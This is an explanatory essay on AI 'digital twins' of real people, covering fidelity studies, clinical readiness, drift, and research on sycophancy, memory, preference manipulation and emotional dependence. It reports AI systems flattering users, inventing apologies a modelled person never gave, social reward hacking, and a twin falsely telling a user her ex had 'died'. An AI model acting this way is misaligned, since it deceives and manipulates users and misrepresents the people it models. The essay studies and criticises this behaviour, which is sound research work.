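The 0.85 and 0.20 figures measure different things. The 0.85 is a ratio of agreement rates, and a model can get most of that score from general knowledge of people. The 0.20 measures only how well twins distinguish one person from another on a given question.

Park and colleagues also reported correlations, which were much higher, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose everyone in a group strongly agrees that loyalty matters and strongly disagrees that cruelty is funny. A model that gives every member those two answers will match each person's pattern perfectly, but its correlation across people will be zero because it doesn't distinguish anyone from anyone else.

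The questions differed as well. The General Social Survey is public and decades old, so an LLM may have learned a lot about how Americans answer it. An earlier test of twins from the mega-study's own panel, which used familiar surveys and experiments, gave a relative accuracy of 88%, slightly above the interview agents' 85%. Twins built from the same panel's answers can therefore score very well on one measure and poorly on another. The 0.20 is more relevant to someone who wants to know how their partner differs from other people of the same age and background.

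In 2026 Park and colleagues revised their paper and reran the test with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released that September. They first removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Agents built from interviews alone matched 69.4% of participants' answers, and those built from interviews and surveys together matched 72.8%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 65.6% and 68.3%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The normalised scores rose to 0.88 and 0.92.

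The revision also measured eight distortions, several of them taken from the mega-study. Seven were roughly half as large in agents built from interviews and surveys as in agents given only demographic facts, though none disappeared. The eighth, hyper-rationality, did not shrink at all. The interview-and-survey agents agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic agent 64% of the time, which reverses the mega-study's finding on individuation. In five economic games played for real money, no version of the agents predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice. A long interview seems to help a model predict what people say about themselves more than what they do when something is at stake.

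These are the best published results for this kind of twin, and they weaken the case that poor individuation is inherent to the technology. They don't disprove the 0.20 result, because the two teams tested different people on different questions. Three authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The team designed the study, collected the data and did the first analysis before the company was founded, then revised the work afterwards.

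### What researchers have tested on feelings and relationships

The mega-study found encouragingly higher than average correlations on outcomes to do with conflict, helping others, understanding other people and personality. For how far people felt a lack of control, the correlation was 0.555 for the full twins, compared with 0.105 for twins with demographic facts alone. That outcome isn't typical, because the researchers chose it to show how much correlation can improve while accuracy barely changes. Correlations were lower where one answer would make a person look better than another, and the twins seemed to favour the more respectable answer. Many questions about close relationships are of this kind, so if a man resents looking after his mother, his twin may well report only devotion.

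The 2026 rerun by Park and colleagues includes a measure of neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, low or easily upset. On a scale from 1 to 5, agents built from interviews missed people's scores by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.76 for agents built from demographic facts. Interviews reduced the error more for neuroticism than for the other four traits. But neuroticism describes how someone generally feels, and two people with the same score can react very differently to the same remark.

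The overreaction to emotional text described in the last section resembles a result from the 2024 study. Two of its experiments dealt with emotional responses to unfairness and with the perceived benefits of stepping into a conflict. The effects were 0.40 and 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) among the participants, but 1.48 and 2.98 among the interview agents, more than three times as large. Some of this exaggeration is statistical, because when agents' answers vary too little, any difference between groups looks bigger in standard deviations.

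*Blocking the Reflection*, the review of AI in mental health, cites a study that followed 183 people with major depression for ten months and used phone sensor readings to predict the severity of their depression up to three weeks ahead. The predictions accounted for at least 80% of the variation in severity. That figure may partly reflect stable differences between patients, since someone who is severely depressed one week is often still severely depressed the next. The review also cites a year-long study of 29 people with bipolar disorder, in which activity data allowed only modest predictions of coming episodes. Neither study involved a twin that speaks or simulates a relationship.

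None of these studies tested whether a twin could predict how a named person would feel after an event in their own life, how that person's partner would react to a particular message, or whether a conversation between them would end in a quarrel. The AI YOU conflict test, described in the last section, tested whether models could recognise conflict in an exchange that had already taken place. A direct test would record the twin's prediction before a conversation and both partners' accounts of how they felt afterwards. It would then compare the twin's accuracy with that of a close friend and of a simple guess based on how often each outcome had happened before. The last comparison is needed because, if Ben gets angry in only one conversation in five, his twin could score 80% by never predicting anger.

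Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, comes to a similar view of the gap. He separates fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, and argues that the existing evidence covers short tests of human-likeness and questionnaire answers. What it lacks is judgement over a long period by people who know the person well. He proposes to score a twin by how badly a judge does at telling it from the original:

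indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × judge's accuracy − 1|

A twin's score depends on who judges it. Suppose Ana sees pairs of messages, one from Ben and one from his twin, and picks out Ben's 75% of the time. The twin scores 0.5. If a stranger judges the same twin and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, the twin scores a perfect 1. The score also depends on the number and timing of exchanges, because ten over six months would expose different failures than ten thousand in a week. Brunet's paper is a single-author conceptual preprint, and he has not yet run the experiments it proposes.

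### Readiness for clinical use

The case for an accurate twin is strongest in psychiatry, because doctors often find the right antidepressant by trial and error. But *Blocking the Reflection* concludes that the field's technology, infrastructure and regulation are not ready for full patient-level twins.

The review names seven hurdles. Patient data sits in incompatible systems, and models have to stay valid as patients change. Many prototypes produce a prediction but no guidance on what a clinician should do. Regulators require human oversight, clinicians need explanations they can understand, and voice recordings, locations and private messages need strong protection. The last hurdle, probably the most serious, is the shortage of prospective evidence. In a prospective test, researchers make predictions about current patients and wait to see what happens, instead of checking a model against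 old records. Most psychiatric models have been validated only on old records or not at all, and the reviewers knew of none that had been tested prospectively.

The tools that a twin might combine are modest so far. One model, based on data from 9,042 patients, helps to choose among ten antidepressants. Given one patient who responded to treatment and one who didn't, it would rate the responder as more likely to respond about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even good advice may fail to help. In a study of written cases, doctors with an LLM's support scored 76%, while the LLM alone scored 92%, because the doctors mostly kept to their first ideas. LLMs are also poor at identifying questions they can't answer reliably, which is a serious fault in a system that estimates the risk of relapse.

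The reviewers are optimistic in the longer run. They cite a "SCOTUS-bot" that correctly predicted six of seven US Supreme Court decisions as a sign that LLMs can model well-documented individuals. But the bot did not consistently predict individual justices' votes, and a psychiatric twin has to be right about the individual. Before clinical use, they suggest testing the twin in simulated hospitals, then in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions that do not affect care, and then in a prospective trial.

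### A correct prediction with the wrong label

A prospective trial could still miss a twin that makes correct predictions for the wrong reason. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system that predicts a patient's missed appointments but records the cause as low motivation, when it is actually unreliable transport. Suppose Diego's twin predicts that low motivation will make him miss six of his next ten appointments, and he misses six. The twin scores perfectly on every measure above, but its description of Diego is false, because he wants to come and his bus often doesn't arrive.

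This is a failure of construct validity, like a smartwatch that records a bike ride as stress, but it is harder to notice because the prediction comes true. A therapist who acts on the label and assumes that Diego lacks motivation may spend the next session on his commitment to treatment, when a video call would have solved the problem.

Low motivation and problems with the bus service would both explain Diego's six missed appointments, so more data of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. A model that predicts his attendance more accurately might only be tracking the bus service more closely. The clinic could ask Diego why he missed the appointments. It could also pay for taxis, and if his attendance recovered, low motivation would be a poor explanation.

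In another of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples, a system treats delayed replies as a sign of low conscientiousness when the person is busy caring for someone. A model of a couple could easily make the same mistake and record slow replies as coldness. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether a system relies on stand-ins such as accent, fatigue, disability or income, as well as measuring its overall accuracy. This check is more urgent given the mega-study's finding that twins rely heavily on demographic facts.

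### Changes in the person and in the model

A fidelity score measures how closely a twin matches the person only on the day of the test. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish two ways an accurate twin can become less accurate later. A twin that is never updated becomes stale as the person changes, while one that keeps updating can drift, because new data may make it less like the person.

Even a perfect copy of someone's answers would soon be out of date by this standard. The participants in the 2026 rerun matched only about 80% of their own answers after two weeks. Some of the mismatch comes from carelessness or indifference to the question, but people are generally less consistent over longer gaps. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with results from the General Social Survey's own panels, which re-interview people after two years, and found that two-week consistency was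 higher for 108 of them. They have tested their agents only against the two-week standard, so their results offer little evidence about a twin that someone built before a divorce and consults three years after it.

The underlying model can also change while the person stays the same. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and kept the 2024 interviews, agreement on the survey rose by about four points, but the correlation between agents and people in the economic games fell slightly, from 0.51 to 0.48. When given only demographic profiles, the newer model also produced answers that varied less from person to person than the older model's. A provider that upgrades its LLM could therefore change every customer's twin without changing their data, and a user might mistake the twin's new manner for a change in the person.

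A provider could tell these causes apart by regularly asking the person and the twin the same set of questions. If the old and new models give different answers from the same stored data, the difference comes from the model. If the person's answers have changed but the twin's haven't, the twin is out of date. If the twin's answers have changed but the person's haven't, and the LLM is the same, the updates are probably at fault. The person would have to answer the questions again every few months, and customers may have bought a twin to avoid that kind of effort.

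Brunet thinks that over long periods a twin should aim for "climate fidelity", which means reproducing the range of responses the person might give, with the right frequencies. He considers matching the person's exact answers the wrong goal over such periods, and compares it to forecasting the weather on a particular day. A faithful twin of Ben would be irritable about as often as Ben and over the same sorts of things, but not necessarily on the same days. Brunet also conjectures that a twin that "knows" its operators can reset it to an earlier copy will not, over the years, keep behaving like someone who has to live with the consequences of what he says, such as an unforgivable remark to his sister.

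A griefbot represents someone who has died, so no one can check its answers by asking that person new questions. Developers can withhold some of the person's messages from the bot and test whether it reproduces them, which measures how closely it matches the person at the time they wrote those messages. Relatives can judge whether the bot sounds right by comparing it with their memories of the person, but after months of talking to the bot, they may have mixed those memories with memories of the bot.

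## Whose interests the twin serves

Even if a twin were perfectly accurate, its provider would have to choose between accurate replies, which can hurt the reader, and comforting ones, which can misrepresent the person the twin models.

Suppose Nadia builds a twin of her former partner, Tom, from six years of messages. Tom ended the relationship and doesn't know that the twin exists. He has an interest in not being credited with things he never said, and perhaps in not having a twin. Nadia wants comfort tonight, though in a year she may wish she had spent the time getting over him. Her sister and Tom's new girlfriend never use the twin, but it may affect how Nadia treats them, and some of the messages are probably about them. The company that provides the twin charges Nadia by the month, so it loses income if she recovers and cancels.

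The provider could align the twin with any of several targets.

| Target | What the twin would do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Reply as Tom would | It repeats his cruelty along with his jokes |
| Tom's considered wishes | Reply as Tom, on reflection, would want | Nobody has asked him, and he may want no twin |
| Nadia's approval | Give the reply she rates highest | It tells her what she wants to hear |
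| Nadia's long-term good | Give the reply that leaves her better off in a year | Someone else may decide what is good for her |
| The provider's revenue | Keep her subscribed | The company profits if she doesn't recover |

The targets often lead to the same answer. If Nadia asks where she and Tom had their first dinner, the correct answer serves everyone. The targets conflict when the truth about Tom is unwelcome.

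### When fidelity and kindness conflict

If Tom mocked Nadia's job whenever they argued, a faithful twin of him would do the same, and it would be available at any hour. A faithful twin can also work against the person it represents, as with Maya, the designer whose twin copied the deference she regretted.

A kind twin causes a different problem. In July 2026 The New Yorker published the story of Gaia Alari, a 36-year-old artist in Bergamo who built a replica of her father, Gabriele, a 77-year-old retired doctor who was alive and could help shape it. According to rawveg's retelling, *The Better Father*, the replica presented episodes Alari had described to it, slightly altered, as its own memories. It also gave the apologies her father had never managed to give, and had none of his defensiveness. Alari asked why she needed to talk to the real Gabriele "if this one is better".

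This family's experience shows how hard it is to say whom such an apology serves, though one case doesn't establish that replicas make people value their parents less. Gabriele may have wanted to apologise for years without finding the words, in which case the replica failed on fidelity but expressed his considered wishes. He may equally have thought he had nothing to apologise for. Alari could still ask him, which is impossible when the person modelled is dead, as with a griefbot, and unlikely when they are an ex-partner.

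Involving the represented person helps only up to a point. In *my ai mom*, the journalist Kushner describes spending six months with his mother and a startup called Eternos, recording her voice and hundreds of her stories for a twin. She could choose what to tell and how. But Gabriele also took part, and the replica still apologised.

How much a twin's fidelity matters also depends on what the user wants it for. A user rehearsing a confrontation with a defensive father needs a defensive twin, while one who wants comfort, and understands that the words are invented, may be better off with a gentle twin. The gentle version becomes a problem when the user takes it as evidence about the father.

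### How approval produces an idealised replica

Nadia asks Tom's twin whether they could try again. The software drafts two replies. The first, in which Tom refuses to reconcile, has a fidelity of 0.7, because the real Tom would probably say something like it, and a predicted user rating of 0.2. The second, in which he apologises and says he misses her, has a fidelity of 0.1 and a predicted rating of 0.9.

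The software gives fidelity a weight of *w* and the rating a weight of 1 − *w*, and sends the reply with the higher total:

refusal = 0.7*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.5*w*

apology = 0.1*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.8*w*

The totals are equal when *w* = 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54. Below that, the apology scores higher. A provider that weighted the two goals equally would therefore send the apology, which scores 0.50 against 0.45 for the refusal, although the refusal is seven times as faithful.

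In a real product, the weight on fidelity is probably much lower than a half, because ratings are easier to collect. Nadia supplies them all the time by tapping a thumbs-up or carrying on talking, but the provider would need Tom to measure fidelity.

Providers can also train the LLM itself to give replies that people approve of. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the LLM to produce more replies of that kind. An LLM trained this way may lean towards agreeable answers before Nadia has rated anything. This could explain why the twin of Martin, the invented technology enthusiast, kept his slang but lost his pushiness.

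Users can do the same thing by hand. In the program that turns colleagues into "skills", a user can type "he would not say that" in response to a reply. The user can do this when the reply is wrong, but also when it is accurate and unwelcome, and the program cannot tell the two cases apart.

Many such choices produce an idealised replica, a twin that keeps the person's recognisable traits and loses the ones the user disliked. Nadia's ratings do preserve some accuracy, because she would give a low rating to a Tom who used the wrong nickname or forgot their dog, but they don't preserve the traits she would rather forget. A user may therefore find an idealised replica more convincing than an accurate twin.

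### Sycophancy in personal advice

The worked example assumes that people prefer to hear that they are right. Good evidence for this comes from research on sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for the user. The experiments used general chatbots, so their findings apply to twins only by analogy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 LLMs endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, across three sets of questions and statements, the models did so 49% more often than people did. For one set, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of the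 posts.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Compared with a critical chatbot, a sycophantic one raised their belief that they had been in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

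Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could push models further towards appeasement and has probably done so already.

In one experiment, half the participants were told that a person wrote the reply and half that an AI did. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less, but its endorsement changed their judgement just as much. Labelling Tom's twin as an AI may therefore do little to weaken its influence.

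The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the harm of flattery from the benefit of being challenged. They measured only intentions, after a single exchange. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to keep their position.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A digital twin of that person should supply the missing view, but if Nadia quarrels with her sister and consults her sister's digital twin, a sycophantic reply would show her sister backing down. No one has tested the effect of this, but it seems likely to be more persuasive than a chatbot's approval, because the person with the most reason to object would appear to have agreed.

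### Whether memory increases sycophancy

Every twin depends on stored information about people, and several experiments have tested whether such information makes a model more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual ones, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts and asked whether the user had done anything wrong. They had adapted the descriptions from Reddit posts whose writers were judged by other Reddit users to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't at least suggest that the user was partly at fault.

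Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile summarizing what the conversations revealed about the student. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
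| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A short profile had a larger effect than the full conversations in three of the five models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. This is a concern for twins, which usually run on a profile and an instruction to stay in character. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic when given conversations unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from long prompts in general. The study left out romantic conflicts, where Tom's twin would be most likely to go wrong.

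In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer looked for the fault in the memory software itself. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question with either the whole conversation or the memories extracted from it in the prompt. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without this context but got wrong with it by siding with the user.

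On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time when given memories from three commercial systems. The rate rose much less on science and medicine questions, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. So GPT 5.1's resistance in the student experiment doesn't mean that newer models are safe with every kind of memory.

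Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to memory extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. If Nadia says that Tom left because she was too honest, and the chatbot gives her three reasons to doubt it, the memory may contain only "Tom left because she was too honest", and the next conversation starts from that claim. When the simulated users admitted their mistakes, the switching rate for one system fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, so the software could record a change of mind when a user stated it. The researchers also reduced sycophancy by storing the assistant's side of the conversation and by summarising the history instead of extracting separate notes.

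Stored memories can lead a model to flatter people as well as mislead them. *PersistBench* (2026), another test of long-term memory, describes models that affirmed the self-image implied by a user's profile and deferred to the user's claimed expertise. Nadia's account of herself as the one who always forgave would be the kind of memory that could prompt such flattery.

### The case for personalisation

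The same experiments also provide evidence for personalisation. When Bensal and colleagues stored correct beliefs instead of mistaken ones, the model correctly answered 72% to 87% of the moral questions it had previously got wrong, and 38% to 43% of the science questions. Memory therefore reinforced correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. A system that remembers a user's allergy, or that their last reconciliation ended badly, can give better advice than one that starts afresh each time.

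*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) offers the most useful evidence for deciding when personalisation helps. Kelley and Riedl gave nine LLMs randomly generated user profiles with details such as personality traits, age and education. They then measured emotional validation separately from independence, meaning a model's willingness to question the user's assumptions and hold its position.

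Profiles generally made the replies more validating and more hedged. Their effect on independence depended on the model's role. When the models answered personal questions as advisers, a profile made them more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem, often by pointing to the user's own traits. When they judged who was at fault in a quarrel, a profile made no difference to their independence. When they debated with the user as a peer, a profile made them more open to the user's position. In longer debates, which the researchers ran with only one model, that model gave up its position significantly more often when the challenger drew on detailed personal experience.

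A provider can therefore give a twin a comforting tone and still keep its judgement independent. The adviser effect might help a twin of Nadia's old professor, but Tom's twin is closer to a peer, as are most twins of friends, partners and siblings. The study also used random profiles without the history of the user's opinions that caused the trouble in the memory experiments, and an LLM, not a person, judged the replies.

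Another argument for personalisation is that it works. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on AI financial advice, cites earlier research in which personalised messages changed people's behaviour and sometimes outperformed generic ones. This helps when a message encourages someone to take their medicine, but it works against Nadia when the message encourages her to renew her subscription. Personalisation makes a system better at reaching its target, so its value depends on which target in the first table the provider has chosen.

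### Socioaffective alignment

Ratings are a poor guide to what is good for Nadia, partly because the twin affects the person who gives them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this problem. Socioaffective alignment means judging a system's alignment within the relationship it forms with a user, where each changes the other over time.

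Conventional methods assume that a person has stable goals that predate the system and gives feedback on how well the system meets them. In a relationship, both the goals and the feedback can change. Nadia may come to want different things because of the twin and rate it more kindly because she has grown fond of it.

Kirk and colleagues say an interaction feels like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and the past carries over into the present. They expected chatbots to develop these features slowly, as personalisation improved. A twin of someone the user already loves has much of this from the first day. Nadia has six years of history with Tom, so another chatbot couldn't replace his twin for her.

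The main danger they describe is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In social reward hacking, a system uses emotional cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. The apology from Tom's twin would be an example if it earned a high rating and left Nadia worse off. Some companies may see little wrong with it. The chief executive of Replika, which makes companion chatbots, has described a companion that "never criticises you" as naturally easy to fall in love with.

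The theory describes three dilemmas within a single user and links each to a psychological need. It links the conflict between present comfort and future benefit to competence, the need to master tasks and change one's circumstances. A twin that soothes Nadia every night may leave her with less practice at getting through an evening alone. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some systems should deliberately add friction, for example by making help slightly harder to get, so that people keep their own abilities.

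Autonomy is the need to make choices that are one's own. After four months of warm conversations with the twin, Nadia decides to ask the real Tom to meet her. The decision feels like hers, but the twin's invented apology may have produced it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still struggle to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from those caused by undue influence.

The third need is relatedness, the feeling of belonging and connection. A twin might partly meet this need but also make human relationships seem like hard work, since real people get tired, disagree and expect something in return. Alari's question about the better Gabriele is an example. Whether such systems reduce loneliness or increase reliance is a question for trials, which the next section covers.

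Kirk and colleagues offer a framework, but they report no experiment of their own and give no rule for what to do when the needs conflict. Their framework concerns a user and an AI system, while a twin also involves the person it models. Nadia could become more competent, more autonomous and better connected while the twin kept misrepresenting Tom, so a provider would have to protect his interests separately.

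### Preferences that the twin itself changes

Doing what the user wants doesn't resolve these difficulties for the provider if the system can change what the user wants, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In their model, a person's cognitive state, θ, covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores the system's actions. Those actions can move the person from one state to another. A designer who wants to maximise the total score must therefore choose whether to score actions by the person's reward function at the start, at the end, or at each moment along the way.

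One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first exposure −100 because he hates it, and every later one +100 because by then he loves them. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even on the second exposure and comes out ahead on the third, so its best strategy is to convert him.

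Judging by final preferences is worse, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. The converted Bob approves of everything that led to his conversion, so the system gains by manipulating him even if it has only one step to do it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the common practice of training LLMs on people's ratings of finished answers, since a rater may score an answer highly because it persuaded them.

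Serving a person's initial preferences can trap them, even though it seems safer. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves those preferences will try to keep him one, even if he begins to have doubts. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns, although he might have come to question them. Such a system can even change the person. Derek longs to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

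Nadia's preferences could change in a similar way. Suppose the provider sets *w* at 0.55, just high enough that refusing to reconcile outscores apologising, by 0.475 to 0.460. Over the following months, the twin is slightly warmer than Tom in small things, where this does little harm to fidelity. Nadia gets used to this, and the rating she would give a refusal falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The refusal now scores 0.43 and the apology still scores 0.46, so the twin apologises, even though neither the provider's formula nor Tom's mind has changed.

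Holding the twin to Nadia's initial wish seems right if she wanted to get over Tom, but wrong if she wanted to keep him forever, because she may be starting to recover. Following her final preferences has the opposite problem, since they may reflect the twin's influence in the first case and recovery in the second. In each case, someone has to judge whether the change in her preferences was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story about Bob, with exactly the same numbers, can make the influence look desirable.

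A provider can't solve this problem by having the system plan over a shorter period. A system that considers only the next reply has less opportunity to influence someone over a long period, but it also ignores the later harm from a reply that pleases now. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Each either allowed influence that people might reasonably reject or made the system so cautious that it could do very little.

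The most cautious-sounding of their proposals permits the system to influence a person only if every version of that person it could produce would be at least as satisfied with the result as with having no system. Both the Nadia who wanted to recover and the Nadia who now wants the twin would have to accept the result. A twin that helped her find an old recipe in the messages might pass, while one that invented an apology probably wouldn't. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The test also covers only one person's preferences. If the provider extended it to Tom, his objection alone would rule out the twin.

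## Emotional dependence on a twin

A twin can change how much its user wants to keep talking to it. Emotional dependence is reliance on a system for comfort or connection that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify, so a widower who talks to a twin of his wife every evening but still sees his friends isn't dependent in this sense. Someone who spends half an hour a day with a twin may be dependent if she has tried to stop and keeps turning down invitations to stay home with it.

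### How dependence can form

Suppose Nadia wakes at two in the morning and misses Tom. Her sister is asleep and has already heard a lot about him. The twin replies within seconds and Nadia feels better, which makes her a little more likely to open the app the next time she is upset instead of waiting until morning. People who use griefbots give similar reasons. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month. They valued its constant availability partly because they feared wearing out the people around them. When one woman told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend answered that what was done was done and she had to move forward.

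The twin's replies also come to suit the user. Nadia corrects the twin when it sounds wrong, and training on her approval makes it gentler than the real Tom, who might have ignored her for days after a quarrel. A user quoted in *分手后最狠的一招* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), said that an AI ex sounded very much like the original but was easier to win over.

The process so far is much the same with an invented companion, but with a twin of a real person, the user's attachment exists before the first message. Nadia already loves Tom and is looking for traces of him. Bereaved people do something similar. Eisma, de Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*, measured how much attention 72 bereaved adults chose to give to pictures of the person they had lost. Worse grief symptoms and a stronger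 lingering attachment were associated with more attention to the pictures. The study didn't involve AI, but it suggests that a twin may appeal most to the people who are coping worst.

Time with any chatbot can replace time with people, but a twin can also take the place of the person it models. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) discusses a hypothetical "PremorbidBot", a twin of someone with dementia as they were before the illness. A daughter whose mother no longer remembers her could talk to the twin instead of her mother. Manevich and Haber rate the risk of displacement as high for this bot and low for griefbots, which model people who have died. The rating for griefbots seems too low, since a griefbot can still displace friends or a new partner.

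As Nadia sees fewer people, she has fewer other sources of comfort, and a night without the twin becomes harder. If she deletes the app, she misses Tom again, and reinstalling it brings relief. Unlike someone who gives up an invented companion, she would also have to face the original breakup, which the twin may have helped her put off.

Some users make their twins harder to ignore. According to 凤凰网, people have connected an AI version of an ex-partner to the messaging app WeChat so that it contacts them first, and have delayed its replies by several minutes so that it seems busy cooking or working late. One woman hoped that her AI ex would get her through the worst of the withdrawal after the breakup. It told her that the man who betrayed her had "died" and that it had been with her all along.

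### What trials of ordinary chatbots found

No trial appears to have assigned people to talk to a twin of someone they loved. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from studies of general and companion chatbots, with which participants had no shared past.

In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

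In a month-long trial of ChatGPT, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. A bad month, for example, could have made someone both talk more and feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the slight overall falls in loneliness and socialising.

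The results of the randomised comparisons were more mixed. At equal usage, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants received $100 for completing the study, so the trial provides little evidence about who would have continued unpaid.

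The most informative trial on emotional dependence, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They added this direction, scaled by a factor λ, to the model's activity as it wrote. The model was warmest at λ = +1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. Users would find it harder to override this setting than a prompt instruction by asking the model to behave differently.

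The team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ and to emotional or political topics. The participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the models with a positive λ to those with a negative one. All rows except the last use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding models | Course over the month |
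|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose with all models, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell with all models, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Compared only at the start and end |
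| Emotional and social health | No discernible difference | Compared only at the start and end |

People therefore became more reluctant to part from the relationship-seeking models while losing some of their enthusiasm for them. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also find in addiction. Across all the models, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting while liking the model less. This pattern was roughly four percentage points more common with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, or about one additional person in every 23. When the relationship-seeking model also discussed emotional topics, the difference rose to about nine points, or one additional person in every 11.

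The 23% figure is based on the direction of each person's ratings over a month and is not a rate of dependence. With only four weekly ratings of sadness, some of those directions are probably due to chance. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Emotional topics also raised reliance on the model by 8.6 points compared with political ones, which seems to conflict with the MIT result on personal topics. However, the two trials used different comparisons, and people in the MIT trial who could choose any topic may well have talked about their own lives.

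Attachment peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest model less appealing. The median model released in 2025 behaved like one with λ at 0.28, already more than halfway to the peak. Attachment to a twin could peak at a different level, because declarations of love that seem absurd from an ordinary chatbot would be normal from a twin of the user's husband.

Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to attachment in this trial, but that is only weakly reassuring about twins. The chats were a few weeks old at most, whereas Tom's twin can draw on six years that Nadia remembers too. The participants were a cross-section of the public, and presumably most were not mourning anyone. However, a twin's mistakes may put users off more quickly, because users know what the real person would have said. The trials therefore make it likely that some twins can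 increase attachment without improving well-being, but they can't show by how much.

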